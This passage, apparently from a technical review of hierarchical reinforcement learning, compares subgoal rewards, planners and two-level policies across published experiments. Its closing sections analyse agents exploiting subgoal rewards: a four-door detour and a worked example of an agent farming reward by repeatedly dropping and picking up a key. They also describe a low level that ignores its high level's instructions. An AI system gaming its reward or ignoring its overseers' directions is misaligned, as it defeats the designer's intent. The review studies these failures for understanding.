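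An embedding is a list of numbers that represents something for a neural network. If the method only gives the network this extra input, it is hard to see how it could help REINFORCE before the first success, since REINFORCE learns nothing from a failed episode. After the first success, the input could help the network treat fetching the key and opening the door as different jobs. To help earlier, the subgoals would have to change the reward or the way the agent explores. Yu and Dai, who co-wrote the paper on this method, had already worked on *Skill Reward for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), whose title suggests that it changes the reward.

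### Language-model subgoals in MiniGrid

*Words as Beacons* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Andres and colleagues, 2024) claims a much larger speedup. It reports that PPO agents with subgoals from a language model learned "up to 30 to 200 times" faster than recent methods for sparse rewards. A longer version of the work, *Large Language Models for Structured Task Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning Problems* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Andres and Del Ser, 2025), reports 90–99% fewer training steps, which is 10 to 100 times faster.

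They used six MiniGrid tasks. DoorKey was not one of them, but the two KeyCorridor tasks are similar: the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. At the start of an episode, the language model receives the whole grid as text and writes an ordered list of subgoals. The agent still sees only its usual 7×7 patch. It receives the first subgoal as an extra input, and when it reaches that subgoal it receives the next one. It also earns a subgoal reward:

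$$r_t = r^e_t + \alpha\, r^g_t, \qquad r^g = 1 - \frac{t_g}{t_{\max}} .$$

Here $r^e_t$ is the task's own reward, $t_g$ is the step at which the agent reaches the subgoal, $t_{\max}$ is the step limit, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the subgoal reward, set to 0.2. If the limit is 300 steps and the agent gets the key at step 60, it immediately earns $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$, whether or not it ever opens the door.

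Training takes hundreds of thousands of episodes, and querying a language model at the start of each one would be too slow. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues therefore queried three models (Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek) on 1,000 levels of each task and measured how often their subgoals were wrong. During training, a program took the correct subgoals for each new level and replaced some with wrong ones to match the measured errors. The agents therefore learned from simulated language model subgoals. This method requires a source of correct subgoals for every training level, which is easy to provide in MiniGrid but may not be elsewhere.

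On the smaller KeyCorridor task, Llama named the right objects for 98% of subgoals and produced a fully correct list on 963 of 1,000 levels. On the hardest maze, it got fewer than half of the subgoals right and never produced a fully correct list.

Training with deliberate errors helped agents when the real Llama later supplied their subgoals. Agents trained on perfect subgoals had an average success rate between 63% and 73%, depending on how the program encoded the subgoals. Agents trained with Llama-like errors succeeded between 78% and 98% of the time. Training on perfect subgoals may therefore produce an agent that copes badly with imperfect ones. The more robust agents may have learned to recover from a bad subgoal or simply to give subgoals less weight, and the success rates don't show which.

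### What were the agents 100 times faster than?

The 90–99% figure comes from a comparison with two methods that also use subgoals, AMIGo and L-AMIGo. In both, a second network, the teacher, proposes goals for the agent and has to learn from scratch which goals are worth proposing. L-AMIGo's goals are in words. The comparison is therefore between subgoals from someone who knows the task and subgoals from a teacher that starts with no knowledge of it.

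In several of the tasks, AMIGo and L-AMIGo had not succeeded after a billion steps, so the speedup over them has no exact value. Any figure for these tasks depends on how long the experimenters ran the training, and is better read as "learned where the others failed". The learning curves average three training runs in the 2025 version and five in the 2024 version.

Neither figure is a speed-up over plain PPO. The closest comparison is a test in which the PPO agent received the subgoals as input but no reward for reaching them. It failed to learn four of the six tasks and learned the two in which the agent starts closest to its rewards. This fits the argument about REINFORCE above. When Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues instead rewarded the agent for reaching subgoals without showing it what they were, it learned about as well as with the full method. On the larger KeyCorridor, also showing the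 subgoals made learning only about 15% faster.

The distance to the first reward also seems to explain an odd result on that task. DeepSeek named the right object for only 76% of subgoals, against 93% for Llama and 96% for Qwen, yet agents with DeepSeek-quality subgoals learned fastest when the subgoals described objects. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the wrong subgoals were often closer to the agent than the right ones, so the agent learned early on that following subgoals brings rewards. They tested this by giving agents easy, nearby subgoals for the first million steps, then the normal ones, and report that this made training more efficient. The correct subgoals for a task can therefore be too far apart to teach an untrained agent much.

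The weight of the reward, $\alpha$, also matters. On the larger KeyCorridor, where most subgoals were correct, agents learned faster with a larger $\alpha$, and keeping it at 0.2 reduced efficiency by about 40%. On the hardest maze, a large $\alpha$ heavily rewarded the agent for pursuing wrong subgoals. The value 0.2 is a compromise across tasks, and a designer would not know the best value for a new task in advance.

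Smaller differences in these experiments are less reliable. In 2024, Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues reported that agents struggled on the larger KeyCorridor when subgoals gave the direction and distance to a target, even when the subgoals were perfect, because a wall often blocked the direct path. In 2025, they reported that this type of subgoal worked best on the same task. Agents needed 7% fewer samples than with descriptions of the object and 40% fewer than with sentences. Both versions of the paper list the same PPO settings.

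### A planner for a continuous DoorKey

In MiniGrid the agent moves one square at a time. Jewett and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control*, built a version in which it moves smoothly in any direction and drags objects with a magnet. In this version, the DoorKey task takes hundreds of steps, with a single reward at the end, and the key and the door change position between episodes.

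Goal-Conditioned Reward Shaping starts from a simplified map that a human expert supplies. One kind of map divides the arena into the same squares as ordinary MiniGrid. A coarser kind records only rooms, doors and which objects the agent is near. A planner finds the shortest route on the map and passes the next step to the policy as a subgoal, such as an adjacent square or "pick up key". If the agent strays from the route, the planner finds a new one.

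The agent also receives a shaped reward, which is the task's reward plus a term for progress on the map:

$$r_{\text{shaped}} = r + \gamma\,\Phi(x') - \Phi(x) .$$

The potential $\Phi(x)$ is minus the length of the remaining route from state $x$, and $x'$ is the state after the move. Without the discount, an agent that moves from ten squares away to nine earns $-9 - (-10) = 1$. If it steps back, it loses 1, so it gains nothing by going back and forth.

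Jewett and Saisubramanian prove that neither the subgoals nor the shaped reward changes which policy is best for the original task. An inaccurate map can slow the agent down, but it won't stop a learner that would otherwise reach the best policy. They also describe the map as a way for users to express preferences that the sparse reward leaves out, but their proof implies that the map can't enforce those preferences. Suppose the expert draws a map whose routes go around a vase. The agent will tend to explore those routes first, but the best policy still takes the shortest path, through the vase, so with enough training the agent has no incentive to go around it.

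Jewett and Saisubramanian compared their method with four others, using five training runs for each. All four used expert knowledge or learned landmarks, so none was an ordinary agent with only the sparse reward. The most informative comparison is with Plan-RS, a flat policy that received the same shaped reward but no subgoals. Another method, LTL2Action, received subgoals from the same planner but no shaped reward. In the new method, every agent that learned from experience used a variant of PPO.

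On DoorKey, the full method needed the least experience to learn, followed closely by Plan-RS. LTL2Action also succeeded eventually. As the grid grew, the full method still succeeded almost every time up to 10×10 squares and slightly less often at 12×12, while the other two quickly got worse. The full method also did far better than Plan-RS in a task where the agent had to find its way around walls of lava that were in new places each time. Both methods used the same shaped reward, so in this case the improvement came from telling the agent where to go next.

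The subgoals helped only when the map contained useful information. The coarse map was good enough for DoorKey, which has two rooms and a door. The lava task has only one room, so the coarse map gave little information about how to cross it, and the agent did poorly. The expert also had to avoid treating a door as a full square, because such a map doesn't show which side of the locked door the agent is on, and the planner can then set a subgoal that the agent can't reach. Jewett and Saisubramanian fixed this by assigning each side of the door to the neighbouring square.

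The planner also let the agent handle some new situations without more training, a gain that learning curves on the training tasks would not show. An agent trained on mazes with at most one wall across them succeeded over 90% of the time with two or three walls. Another, trained to deliver red and blue objects, delivered green and yellow ones 60% of the time. Reaching a subgoal in a harder maze is much like reaching one in an easy maze, so the policy can still do it, while the planner chooses the sequence of subgoals.

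### Hand-set doorways slowed a robot down

Subgoals set by a designer don't always help. Johnson and Weitzenfeld (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots*, compared PPO with Option-Critic, a method that learns its own options and when to end each one. Option-Critic receives no subgoals from a designer and no reward for reaching any. A simulated robot had to cross three mazes: a room with small obstacles, a room with one large obstacle, and four rooms joined by gaps in the walls.

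| Maze | PPO: steps to converge | Option-Critic: steps to converge | PPO: path length | Option-Critic: path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small obstacles | 49,191 | 44,886 | 17.4 | 19.2 |
| One large obstacle | 68,684 | 42,028 | 24.2 | 30.2 |
| Four rooms | 459,397 | 175,056 | 29.4 | 31.8 |

These are averages over five runs. The two methods were about equally fast in the easiest maze, and Option-Critic converged more than twice as fast in the hardest, but it settled on longer routes in all three mazes. Johnson and Weitzenfeld call the path lengths about the same, but they differ by 25% in the second maze.

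The rewards in this experiment were not strictly sparse. The robot received a large penalty for hitting a wall and a small one for every other step short of the goal, so it could learn from its failures. The algorithms also differed in ways other than their use of options. PPO did not converge when it explored in its usual way, so Johnson and Weitzenfeld made it take random actions at a rate that fell during training. PPO's objective assumes that the old policy chose the actions, so this change may have affected how well PPO learned. Option-Critic stored and reused past experience, while standard PPO discards each batch after a few updates. Convergence time was measured in maze steps, which favours an algorithm that gets more use out of each step.

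Next they replaced the learned endings with subgoals set by hand, so an option ended only when the robot reached a doorway or the goal. These are the natural choices in the four-room maze, and they divide the route into roughly equal parts. Convergence took 350,398 steps, compared with 163,815 when Option-Critic learned the endings, and the final path was 43.4 steps long instead of 32.4.

Option-Critic explores largely by switching between options, and the hand-set version had fewer chances to switch. Johnson and Weitzenfeld don't conclude that the doorways were bad subgoals. The method also made limited use of the designer's knowledge, which determined when an option ended. Johnson and Weitzenfeld describe no reward for reaching a doorway and no input that told the robot which doorway to head for. In the MiniGrid experiments above, most of the benefit came from the reward for reaching subgoals.

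They also varied how often options end, by changing a setting that discourages the algorithm from ending them.

| Setting | Average length of an option (steps) | Steps to converge | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 1.0 | 91,826 | 31.4 |
| 0.01 (default) | 5.0 | 112,610 | 32.0 |
| 0.05 | 8.7 | 239,665 | 33.8 |
| 0.08 | 45.3 | 500,579 | 50.4 |

Learning slowed as options got longer, and with the last setting the robot had not converged by the experiment's limit of about 500,000 steps. Johnson and Weitzenfeld take this as evidence that a task needs enough subgoals. But the fastest learner's options lasted about one step, and a one-step option is an ordinary action. Elsewhere they describe options this short as a failure that removes the advantage of having options. They point out that the algorithm often picked the same option several times in a row, so it may still have followed one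 option for longer stretches. Even so, long-lasting subgoals probably don't explain Option-Critic's lead over PPO.

A separate test points the other way. Forcing options to end after every step increased convergence time from 118,490 to 172,864 steps. The paper's statistical test rates this difference as highly significant, but a rough check suggests the numbers vary a lot between experiments. Option-Critic with its default settings appears in all four experiments on the four-room maze, and its average convergence time ranges from 112,610 to 175,056 steps. These results should be the same, yet they differ by more than the two types of ending do. The lead over PPO is several times larger than this variation, which is therefore unlikely to explain it.

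### Pretrained sub-policies in two older studies

Some of the most striking results come from agents that had already practised parts of the task. In *Meta Learning Shared Hierarchies*, Frans, Ho and colleagues (2017) trained a set of sub-policies on several related tasks, together with a master policy that chooses among them. For each new task, the agent keeps the sub-policies and learns a new master policy from scratch.

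In the paper's hardest test, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross an obstacle course from the bottom-left corner to the top-right, and it received a reward only for getting there. The hierarchical agent scored 193 and a single PPO policy scored 0. The paper doesn't explain the units, but reaching the corner earns 1, so the score presumably adds up many rewards. An episode lasted 2,000 steps and the master policy chose a sub-policy every 200, so it made only ten decisions. If it had two sub-policies to choose from, there would be 1,024 possible sequences, few enough for random choices to find one that works. The PPO policy had to discover a successful sequence of 2,000 joint movements.

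But the sub-policies had already learned to walk in tasks where the robot had to reach a point at the top or right-hand edge of its world. The obstacle course requires walking in those same two directions. The earlier tasks also rewarded the robot according to its distance from the target, which is far more informative than a single reward at the end. The PPO policy had none of this training. The result of 193 against 0 therefore compares an agent that could already walk up and right with a beginner, so we can't tell from it how much the hierarchy contributed.

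In another experiment, Frans and colleagues did include a flat policy with earlier training. A simulated humanoid had to walk forwards, turn around and crawl back under an obstacle. The hierarchical agent, which had practised walking and crawling separately, scored 14,333. A flat policy with the same practice scored 6,055, and one without practice scored −643. Practice alone accounts for a large part of the difference between the highest and lowest scores, and the hierarchy adds a further gain.

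*CompILE* (Kipf, Li et al., 2019) learned its sub-policies from demonstrations. The agent had a list of three or five objects to visit or pick up in a 10×10 grid world. A program generated the demonstrations by following the shortest paths. A neural network then learned to cut them into segments and imitate each one, without being told where each sub-task ended. A high-level policy could call the resulting sub-policies or choose single moves. It was trained with IMPALA, a policy-gradient algorithm that spreads the work over many machines.

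When the only reward came at the end of the whole list, this was the only agent that learned the pick-up tasks, in which picking up one wrong object could make the episode impossible to complete. A flat agent without demonstrations learned only the easiest task, visiting three objects. Kipf and colleagues also tested an agent that had imitated the same number of demonstrations without cutting them into segments. It failed on the pick-up tasks too, which makes the comparison fairer than one against only an untrained agent. However, the learning curves come from one representative training run, and the only evidence about other runs is their statement that those looked similar. The sub-policies mostly corresponded to places on the grid, although the designer's instructions named types of object.

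The studies gave their agents quite different kinds of help:

| Study | Help that the agent with subgoals or sub-policies received | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues | Subgoals from a view of the whole grid, and a reward for reaching them | AMIGo and L-AMIGo, which learn to propose subgoals |
| Jewett and Saisubramanian | An expert's map, a planner's subgoals and a shaped reward | Plan-RS, with the same shaped reward but no subgoals |
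| Johnson and Weitzenfeld | Learned options and reuse of past experience | PPO with altered exploration |
| Frans and colleagues | Earlier training with a distance-based reward | PPO without earlier training |
| Kipf and colleagues | Sub-policies from demonstrations | A flat agent without demonstrations, and one that imitated them whole |

Kipf and colleagues also ran their tasks with a reward of 1 for each sub-task the agent completed. The flat agent, which had no demonstrations or sub-policies, had failed at almost everything with the sparse reward. With the extra rewards, it learned the tasks in fewer episodes than any other agent, including the hierarchical one.

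## Does the gain come from the hierarchy or from the extra reward?

In the study by Kipf and colleagues, a flat agent came out ahead when it was simply rewarded for each sub-task, so the extra reward may produce much of the speed-up that papers credit to hierarchies. To test this, experimenters have to separate the effects of the subgoal reward, the two-level policy, and the way a two-level policy explores.

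### How far a reward has to travel

Zhai and colleagues leave the hierarchy out, so every agent in their study has a flat policy and only the reward varies. Their theory concerns value iteration, a method for computing the value of every state when the rules of the task are known. It starts with all values at zero, and each sweep through the states applies

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V_k(s') \,\right],$$

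where $V_k(s)$ is the value of state $s$ after $k$ sweeps and $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. A state's new value depends only on the states one step away, so the effect of a reward spreads backwards by one step per sweep.

In a corridor with squares numbered 0 to 12, a reward of 10 at square 12, and $\gamma = 0.9$, square 11 has a value of 10 after one sweep, and square 10 has a value of 9 after two. After four sweeps, squares 8 to 11 have positive values but squares 0 to 7 are still at zero, so an agent that moves towards higher values has no basis for choosing a direction at the start. The start gets a positive value only after 12 sweeps, when it reaches $0.9^{11} \times 10 \approx 3.14$.

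We now add a subgoal reward of 1 at squares 4 and 8, each of which the agent can collect once per episode. After four sweeps, the start has a value of $0.9^3 = 0.73$, because a reward is four steps away. The next reward is also four steps away once the agent has collected the one at square 4 or square 8, so the agent can reach the goal after 4 sweeps instead of 12.

Zhai and colleagues prove that learning from a sparse reward takes as many sweeps as there are steps from start to goal, while subgoal rewards reduce this to the number of steps in the longest gap between consecutive rewards. The placement of subgoals therefore matters more than their number. For example, subgoals at squares 1 and 2 would leave a gap of ten steps, so they would only reduce the sweeps from twelve to ten.

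A sweep is a unit of computation in value iteration, which never has to find the goal by trial and error. A learning agent does, and a subgoal reward also makes its first success of any kind much more likely. In the small Pac-Man game described earlier, one extra point for each food pellet raised the win rate after 1,000 episodes from 0.6% to 78.0%. After 2,500 episodes, agents won 96.0% of their games without the extra reward and 98.4% with it, so the reward mainly changed how soon they learned.

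### When the agent prefers the long way round

The proof covers what Zhai and colleagues call the single-path setting, in which every route to the goal passes through the same subgoals in the same order. In this setting, the agent with subgoal rewards still takes the shortest route.

In their multi-path setting, the agent can reach the goal by different routes with different subgoals. For example, it can enter a room with either a yellow or a green key. If the final reward is not much larger than the subgoal rewards, the agent heads for the nearest subgoal, then for the nearest one from there, until it is close enough to go straight to the goal. It learns to succeed after fewer sweeps, but the nearest subgoals may not be on the shortest route.

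Zhai and colleagues tested both settings in MiniGrid, with agents that saw the whole grid. The single-path task was a maze with small rewards along the way. In the multi-path task, locked doors blocked three routes to the goal, and the agent earned 2 points for each key it picked up and each door it opened. For each entry below, they trained 100 agents with Q-learning and counted how many reached the goal.

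| Task | Training episodes | Successes, final reward only | Successes, with subgoal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-path maze | 18 | 6 | 59 |
| Single-path maze | 36 | 10 | 100 |
| Three locked routes | 40 | 3 | 90 |
| Three locked routes | 160 | 74 | 100 |

DQN, PPO and another policy-gradient algorithm also learned sooner with subgoal rewards.

Another task tested whether subgoal rewards lead agents to take longer routes. The shortest route took 12 steps and had the fewest doors, while a 24-step route had more keys and doors that earned points. All agents received subgoal rewards, but the final reward was 10 for some and 1,000 for others. Of the 100 agents with a final reward of 10, 99 reached the goal after 150 episodes, and all took exactly 24 steps after 3,150 episodes. Agents with a final reward of 1,000 took similarly long routes at first, averaging 22.5 steps after 150 episodes,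 but averaged 12.2 steps by the end.

The discount explains the difference. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a final reward of 10 is worth about 3.1 at the start of the 12-step route and 0.9 at the start of the 24-step route. The agent therefore loses 2.2 points by taking the detour but gains more than that from the extra keys and doors. With a final reward of 1,000, it loses 225 points, far more than all the keys and doors are worth. When the final reward was small, further training made the agent take the detour more consistently, because the detour was the best policy for the reward it received. The shaped reward of Jewett and Saisubramanian avoids this problem because it leaves the best policy unchanged.

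### What a second level could save

Subgoal rewards can thus speed up learning without a hierarchy. The theoretical argument for the hierarchy itself is based on sample complexity, the amount of experience an agent needs to find a nearly optimal policy with high probability.

Wibault, Goldie and colleagues (2026), in *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. For a flat policy with one fixed goal, the bound on the error $\epsilon$ has the form

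$$\epsilon_{\text{flat}} \propto \sqrt{\frac{S A}{(1-\gamma)^3 N}} ,$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $N$ the size of the dataset. (This leaves out a factor for how well the data cover good behaviour.) The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly how many steps ahead the agent has to look. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 100, and its cube is 1,000,000.

A high-level policy that chooses a subgoal every $n$ steps makes fewer decisions over the same period, so its discount factor is $\gamma^n$ instead of $\gamma$. With $n = 10$, $\gamma^n$ is about 0.904 and $1/(1-\gamma^n)^3$ is about 1,140, roughly 870 times smaller than the flat policy's factor. If nothing else changed, the high-level policy would need about 1/870 as much data to reach the same error.

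But the agent also has to learn how to reach the subgoals. Let $\Omega$ be the number of possible subgoals. If neither level can ignore any part of the state, the bound for the whole hierarchy becomes

$$\epsilon_{\text{hier}} \propto \sqrt{\frac{S\,\Omega}{(1-\gamma^n)^3 N}} + \sqrt{\frac{S\,\Omega\, A\, n^3}{N}} .$$

The high level chooses among subgoals instead of actions, so $\Omega$ replaces $A$ in its term. The low level must learn to pursue every subgoal from every state, so its term also contains $\Omega$. With $n = 10$, the low level's factor $n^3$ is 1,000, about as large as the high level's 1,140.

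DoorKey has five useful actions, and a designer might give it three subgoals. With these numbers, the hierarchy needs about 150 times less data than the flat policy for the same bound, compared with 870 times less for the high level alone. The advantage shrinks as $\Omega$ grows and disappears at about 460 subgoals. DoorKey could come close to that number if the high level can choose any situation as a subgoal. The 8×8 grid has 31 squares the agent can stand on, which with four directions and three stages of progress makes as many as 372 subgoals.

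Subgoals that are too far apart also cancel the gain. With $n = 100$, the low level's factor $n^3$ is 1,000,000, the same as the flat policy's. These calculations assume the same constants and data coverage for both policies, so they are only a guide to scaling.

One way to keep $\Omega$ small is to define subgoals relative to the agent, as in "go to the corner ahead" instead of "go to corner A". The agent can then reuse what it learns at one corner at all the others. Wibault, Gorceix and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, warn that merging subgoals can go too far. Suppose two targets are equally far away, one to the left and one to the right. If the agent treats them as the same subgoal because they have the same value, the subgoal doesn't specify which way the low level should go.

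### Learning both levels at once

When both levels learn at the same time, the result of choosing a given subgoal changes as the low level learns. Choosing "get the key" may leave the agent wandering early in training, but later leaves it beside the door with the key. Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification*, give two sufficient conditions for this problem to be learnable.

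Suppose a low-level policy earns $\Delta$ less subgoal reward than the best possible one. Write $P$ and $P^*$ for the probabilities of ending in each state under the two policies, and $R$ and $R^*$ for the reward they collect from the main task. The conditions are

$$\lVert P - P^* \rVert_1 \le 2\Delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad |R - R^*| \le \Delta ,$$

where the bars with the subscript 1 add up the differences over all states. In words, a low-level policy that is nearly as good as the best one at its subgoal must also finish in nearly the same places and earn nearly the same reward from the main task.

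These conditions are easy to break by accident. Suppose a room has two exits, one worth a subgoal reward of 1 and the other 0.99. An agent that always takes the wrong exit loses only 0.01 but ends up somewhere completely different. Or suppose the main task rewards treasure that the subgoal reward ignores. Two low-level policies can then earn the same subgoal reward but collect very different amounts of treasure.

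"Holding the key" in DoorKey also appears to break the condition on where the agent finishes. The agent can often pick up the key from more than one side. It earns the full subgoal reward from any of them but ends up on a different square. A designer could fix this by specifying the square as well as the key. Jonsson and colleagues note that in all known examples that meet their conditions, the best low-level policy always finishes in one particular state.

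When the conditions hold and the reward is sparse, the upper bound for the hierarchical algorithm is lower than that for a comparable flat one by a factor equal to the number of high-level states, or 100 in a building with 100 rooms. The bound is lower because the hierarchical algorithm uses the information that movement works the same way in every room, so experience in one room applies to all of them. The flat algorithm has neither this information nor the rewards for reaching exits, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the hierarchy from that of the extra reward.

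A smaller upper bound on the number of episodes needed does not prove faster learning either, because the flat algorithm may need far fewer episodes than its bound allows. Proving that hierarchies learn faster would require a lower bound showing that no flat algorithm can match them. The two algorithms also have different targets, because the best hierarchical policy is usually not the best policy overall.

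Jonsson and colleagues tested the algorithms on gridworlds of 4 to 324 rooms, each with nine squares, using three random seeds. They measured how many episodes each algorithm needed before it could certify that its policy was good enough. For the hierarchical algorithm, this number grew with the square root of the number of rooms. It grew much faster for the flat algorithm, and the experiment became too slow to run at 121 rooms. With only a few rooms, the hierarchical algorithm took longer than the flat one to certify its policy, although it found a good one sooner.

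### A flat agent that learned from a hierarchical one

In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) ran experiments to separate the possible benefits of hierarchy. Their four tasks required a simulated four-legged robot to walk through a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle out of its way, or push a small block to a target. Every 10 steps, their best hierarchical agent chose a new position for the robot to move to, and its low level earned more reward the closer the robot got to it. Flat agents made almost no progress on the same tasks.

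A hierarchy might help by making the policy easier to train or by making the agent explore better. To test the first explanation, Nachum and colleagues trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchical one. Each training batch for the shadow agent contained 70% its own experience and 30% the hierarchical agent's. If the two-level structure made training easier, the shadow agent should still have performed worse, even with the hierarchical agent's data.

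A flat agent trained on the hierarchical agent's experience did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor. It needed multi-step rewards, a standard technique that adds up the actual rewards over several steps (three worked best) before estimating the rest. A flat agent with multi-step rewards but without the hierarchical agent's experience still made almost no progress, so the flat agent had mostly been missing good experience to learn from.

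Nachum and colleagues then tried to produce such experience without a hierarchy, using two methods. Explore & Exploit trains one flat policy to maximise the task's reward and another to reach random positions, and the agent switches between them at random every few steps. Switching Ensemble trains five flat policies on the task's reward alone and also switches among them at random.

Both methods matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit fell short when the robot had to push a block through a maze, and Switching Ensemble fell short when an obstacle blocked the way. Switching Ensemble is the more informative comparison because it has no subgoals or subgoal rewards. On three tasks, sticking with one policy for a while before trying another was enough to match the hierarchical agent, since this moves the robot further than switching at every step.

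This complicates the question, since an agent that explored well in these tasks needed neither the hierarchy nor the extra reward. However, the subgoals were positions that the high level learned to choose, and a designer's subgoal such as "get the key" carries more information about the task. Nachum and colleagues also caution that they tested only hierarchies that choose at fixed intervals, that they did not test transfer to new tasks, and that sparser rewards may require other kinds of exploration. Part of the structure did matter, because their simpler methods performed worse when a single network replaced the separate networks for each policy.

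There is also evidence that hierarchies help with training itself. *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (de Vries, Moerland and Plaat, 2022) studied agents that store their values in tables, which made it possible to remove the benefits of exploration and of generalising between states. The hierarchical agent still learned better than similar flat ones. It relabels the states it reaches as subgoals, much as Goal Net's hindsight replay does, and so connects two distant moments in an episode, skipping the actions between them. This is closely related to multi-step rewards, the only training benefit that Nachum and colleagues found.

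### A correction six months later

One hierarchical agent seemed to have an advantage in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that requires long sequences of moves between rewards, until its developers ran one more comparison. *Feature Control as Intrinsic Motivation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Dilokthanakul, Pawlowski and colleagues, 2017) describes the agent, whose high level chose a new subgoal every 100 steps. The subgoals were not specific to the game. In one version, the agent had to change the pixels in a chosen part of the screen. In the other, it had to change a chosen feature, a pattern that its neural network had learned to detect.

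The low level's reward combined the game's reward with a reward for the subgoal:

$$r = \beta\, r^{\text{game}} + (1-\beta)\, r^{\text{subgoal}} .$$

With $\beta = 0.75$, the agent that controlled features learned Montezuma's Revenge several times faster than the leading hierarchical agent of the time and far outperformed a flat agent that received only the game's reward.

In a November 2017 update, Dilokthanakul and colleagues reported that a flat agent given the same combined reward did about as well as their hierarchical agent. The extra reward alone could therefore produce the gain they had originally attributed to the hierarchy. They concluded that the high level's decisions had not contributed much, and that the extra reward had probably helped the network learn useful features. The result comes from one game, and subgoals such as "change this patch of pixels" give little guidance about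 what to do next, so a high level with better subgoals might have contributed more.

### Where a flat agent with the same data fell short

*Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals* (Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite result from a comparison in which neither agent received a subgoal reward. In each task, the agent must reach an apple behind a gate in a 3D world. To open the gate, it has to place an object of the right colour on a sensor. In the two easy tasks, the only available object is the right one. The two hard tasks include distracting objects, and the agent must look around to find out which colour it needs.

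Ahuja and colleagues collected data from pairs of people, in which one person gave instructions in ordinary language and the other controlled the character. They trained the low level to imitate how the second person carried out instructions, then froze its weights. The high level learned by imitating the first person's instructions and from the task's reward. It issued a new instruction every 8 steps.

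The flat agent had the same type of network and the same data as the hierarchical agent, and it also learned from the task's reward. It learned to imitate the second person's movements and to predict the first person's instructions. It learned the easy tasks more slowly than the hierarchical agent and failed to learn the hard ones.

Subgoal rewards cannot explain this difference, because there were none, but exploration might. The hierarchical agent explores by trying new instructions, and a low level that can already carry out instructions turns each one into 8 steps of sensible movement. The flat agent experiments with individual movements. Freezing the low level may also have protected its skills from later training, which kept changing all of the flat agent's weights. The comparison does not separate these explanations, but both depend on a competent low level, which the robots in the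 experiments by Nachum and colleagues had to learn from scratch.

The high level also needed both imitation and the task's reward. With only one of them, it learned none of the four tasks in the time available. In the hard tasks it gave more instructions, and more varied ones, including "Drop it", which Ahuja and colleagues suggest it used to correct the low level's mistakes.

### Hierarchies that need rewarded subgoals

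Another test is to remove the reward for subgoals that the agent must still reach. When Molinghen and Lenaerts left laser crossings unrewarded, two subgoal-finding algorithms, MASER and HAVEN, did no better than an ordinary one. MASER picks subgoals from states with a high expected return and rewards the agents for reaching them. HAVEN uses a high-level policy to assign subgoals to the agents.

When Molinghen and Lenaerts rewarded agents for crossing the beams, MASER and HAVEN completed the task easily. The task had four agents and three coloured beams. Each beam is harmless to the agent of the same colour, which can block it so that the others can pass. The ordinary algorithm in the comparison was VDN, which trains teams of agents without subgoals. The comparison used 16 seeds.

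Their explanation is that both algorithms use reward to recognise good subgoals. Until the team has earned a reward for getting past the beams, a crossing looks no more valuable than any other move. The two-level structure therefore did not replace the missing reward here. This result does not apply directly to prior-knowledge subgoals, because a designer can tell the agent that crossing a beam matters. But designers usually do this by adding a reward, and in the smaller laser task described earlier, such a reward also helped VDN, which has no hierarchy.

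### What this means for control

If the subgoal reward accounts for most of the faster learning, a designer can get most of that speed by training a flat policy with a few extra rewards. Faster learning would then be a poor reason to choose a hierarchy. A better reason would be that people can direct a hierarchical agent by changing its subgoals, which they can't do with a flat policy because it has no subgoal input.

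The same applies if the benefit comes from exploration. The shadow agent matched the hierarchical agent on most tasks without receiving subgoals from a high level. A developer who cared only about performance could use a hierarchical agent to gather experience, train a flat agent on it, and deploy the flat agent, which can't be controlled through subgoals.

A reward also has lasting effects on what the agent does. Agents in the four-door experiment by Zhai and colleagues learned to take twice as many steps as necessary because the keys and doors carried large rewards. A designer who adds subgoal rewards to speed up learning also changes which behaviour is best, and the agent may exploit those rewards in ways the designer didn't intend.

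The low level of a hierarchical agent does not necessarily follow the high level. In the agent built by Dilokthanakul and colleagues, setting $\beta$ to 0 rewards the low level only for pursuing its subgoals, and agents trained this way scored very poorly. The best setting put three quarters of the weight on the game's reward. In one recorded sequence, the high level chose a part of the screen with a ladder in it, and the character went there. The high level then chose a different part, but the character collected a key instead, which earned points. Dilokthanakul and colleagues present this as useful flexibility, but for a person trying to direct the agent, it would be a failure to follow instructions.

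The frozen low level used by Ahuja and colleagues is easier to direct in one respect, because further training cannot change how it responds to an instruction. The two levels therefore cannot develop a private code, and the high level has to use instructions that the low level learned from people. An observer can read these instructions to see what the agent is supposed to be doing, but the task success rates do not measure how reliably the low level carries them out.

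## Can rewarding subgoals cause behaviour nobody wanted?

Yes, and one careless line in the reward is enough. Suppose a designer pays a DoorKey agent 0.1 each time it picks up the key. Suppose also that the agent can use MiniGrid's drop action, which the task doesn't require. The agent can then drop the key and pick it up again every two steps. Over an episode of 640 steps it collects about

$$\frac{640}{2} \times 0.1 = 32 ,$$

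while an agent that finishes the task earns at most 1, plus 0.1 for the key.

Discounting narrows the difference but doesn't reverse it. On the 18-step route described earlier, the agent gets the key on step 6. With $\gamma = 0.99$, finishing by that route has a return of 0.92 and looping has a return of 4.8. Looping has the higher return for any pickup reward above about 0.018. The agent also doesn't gain by looping for most of the episode and finishing at the end, because opening the door and walking to the goal takes 12 steps. In that time it could make six more pickups worth 0.6 in total, while reaching the goal on the last permitted step earns only 0.1.

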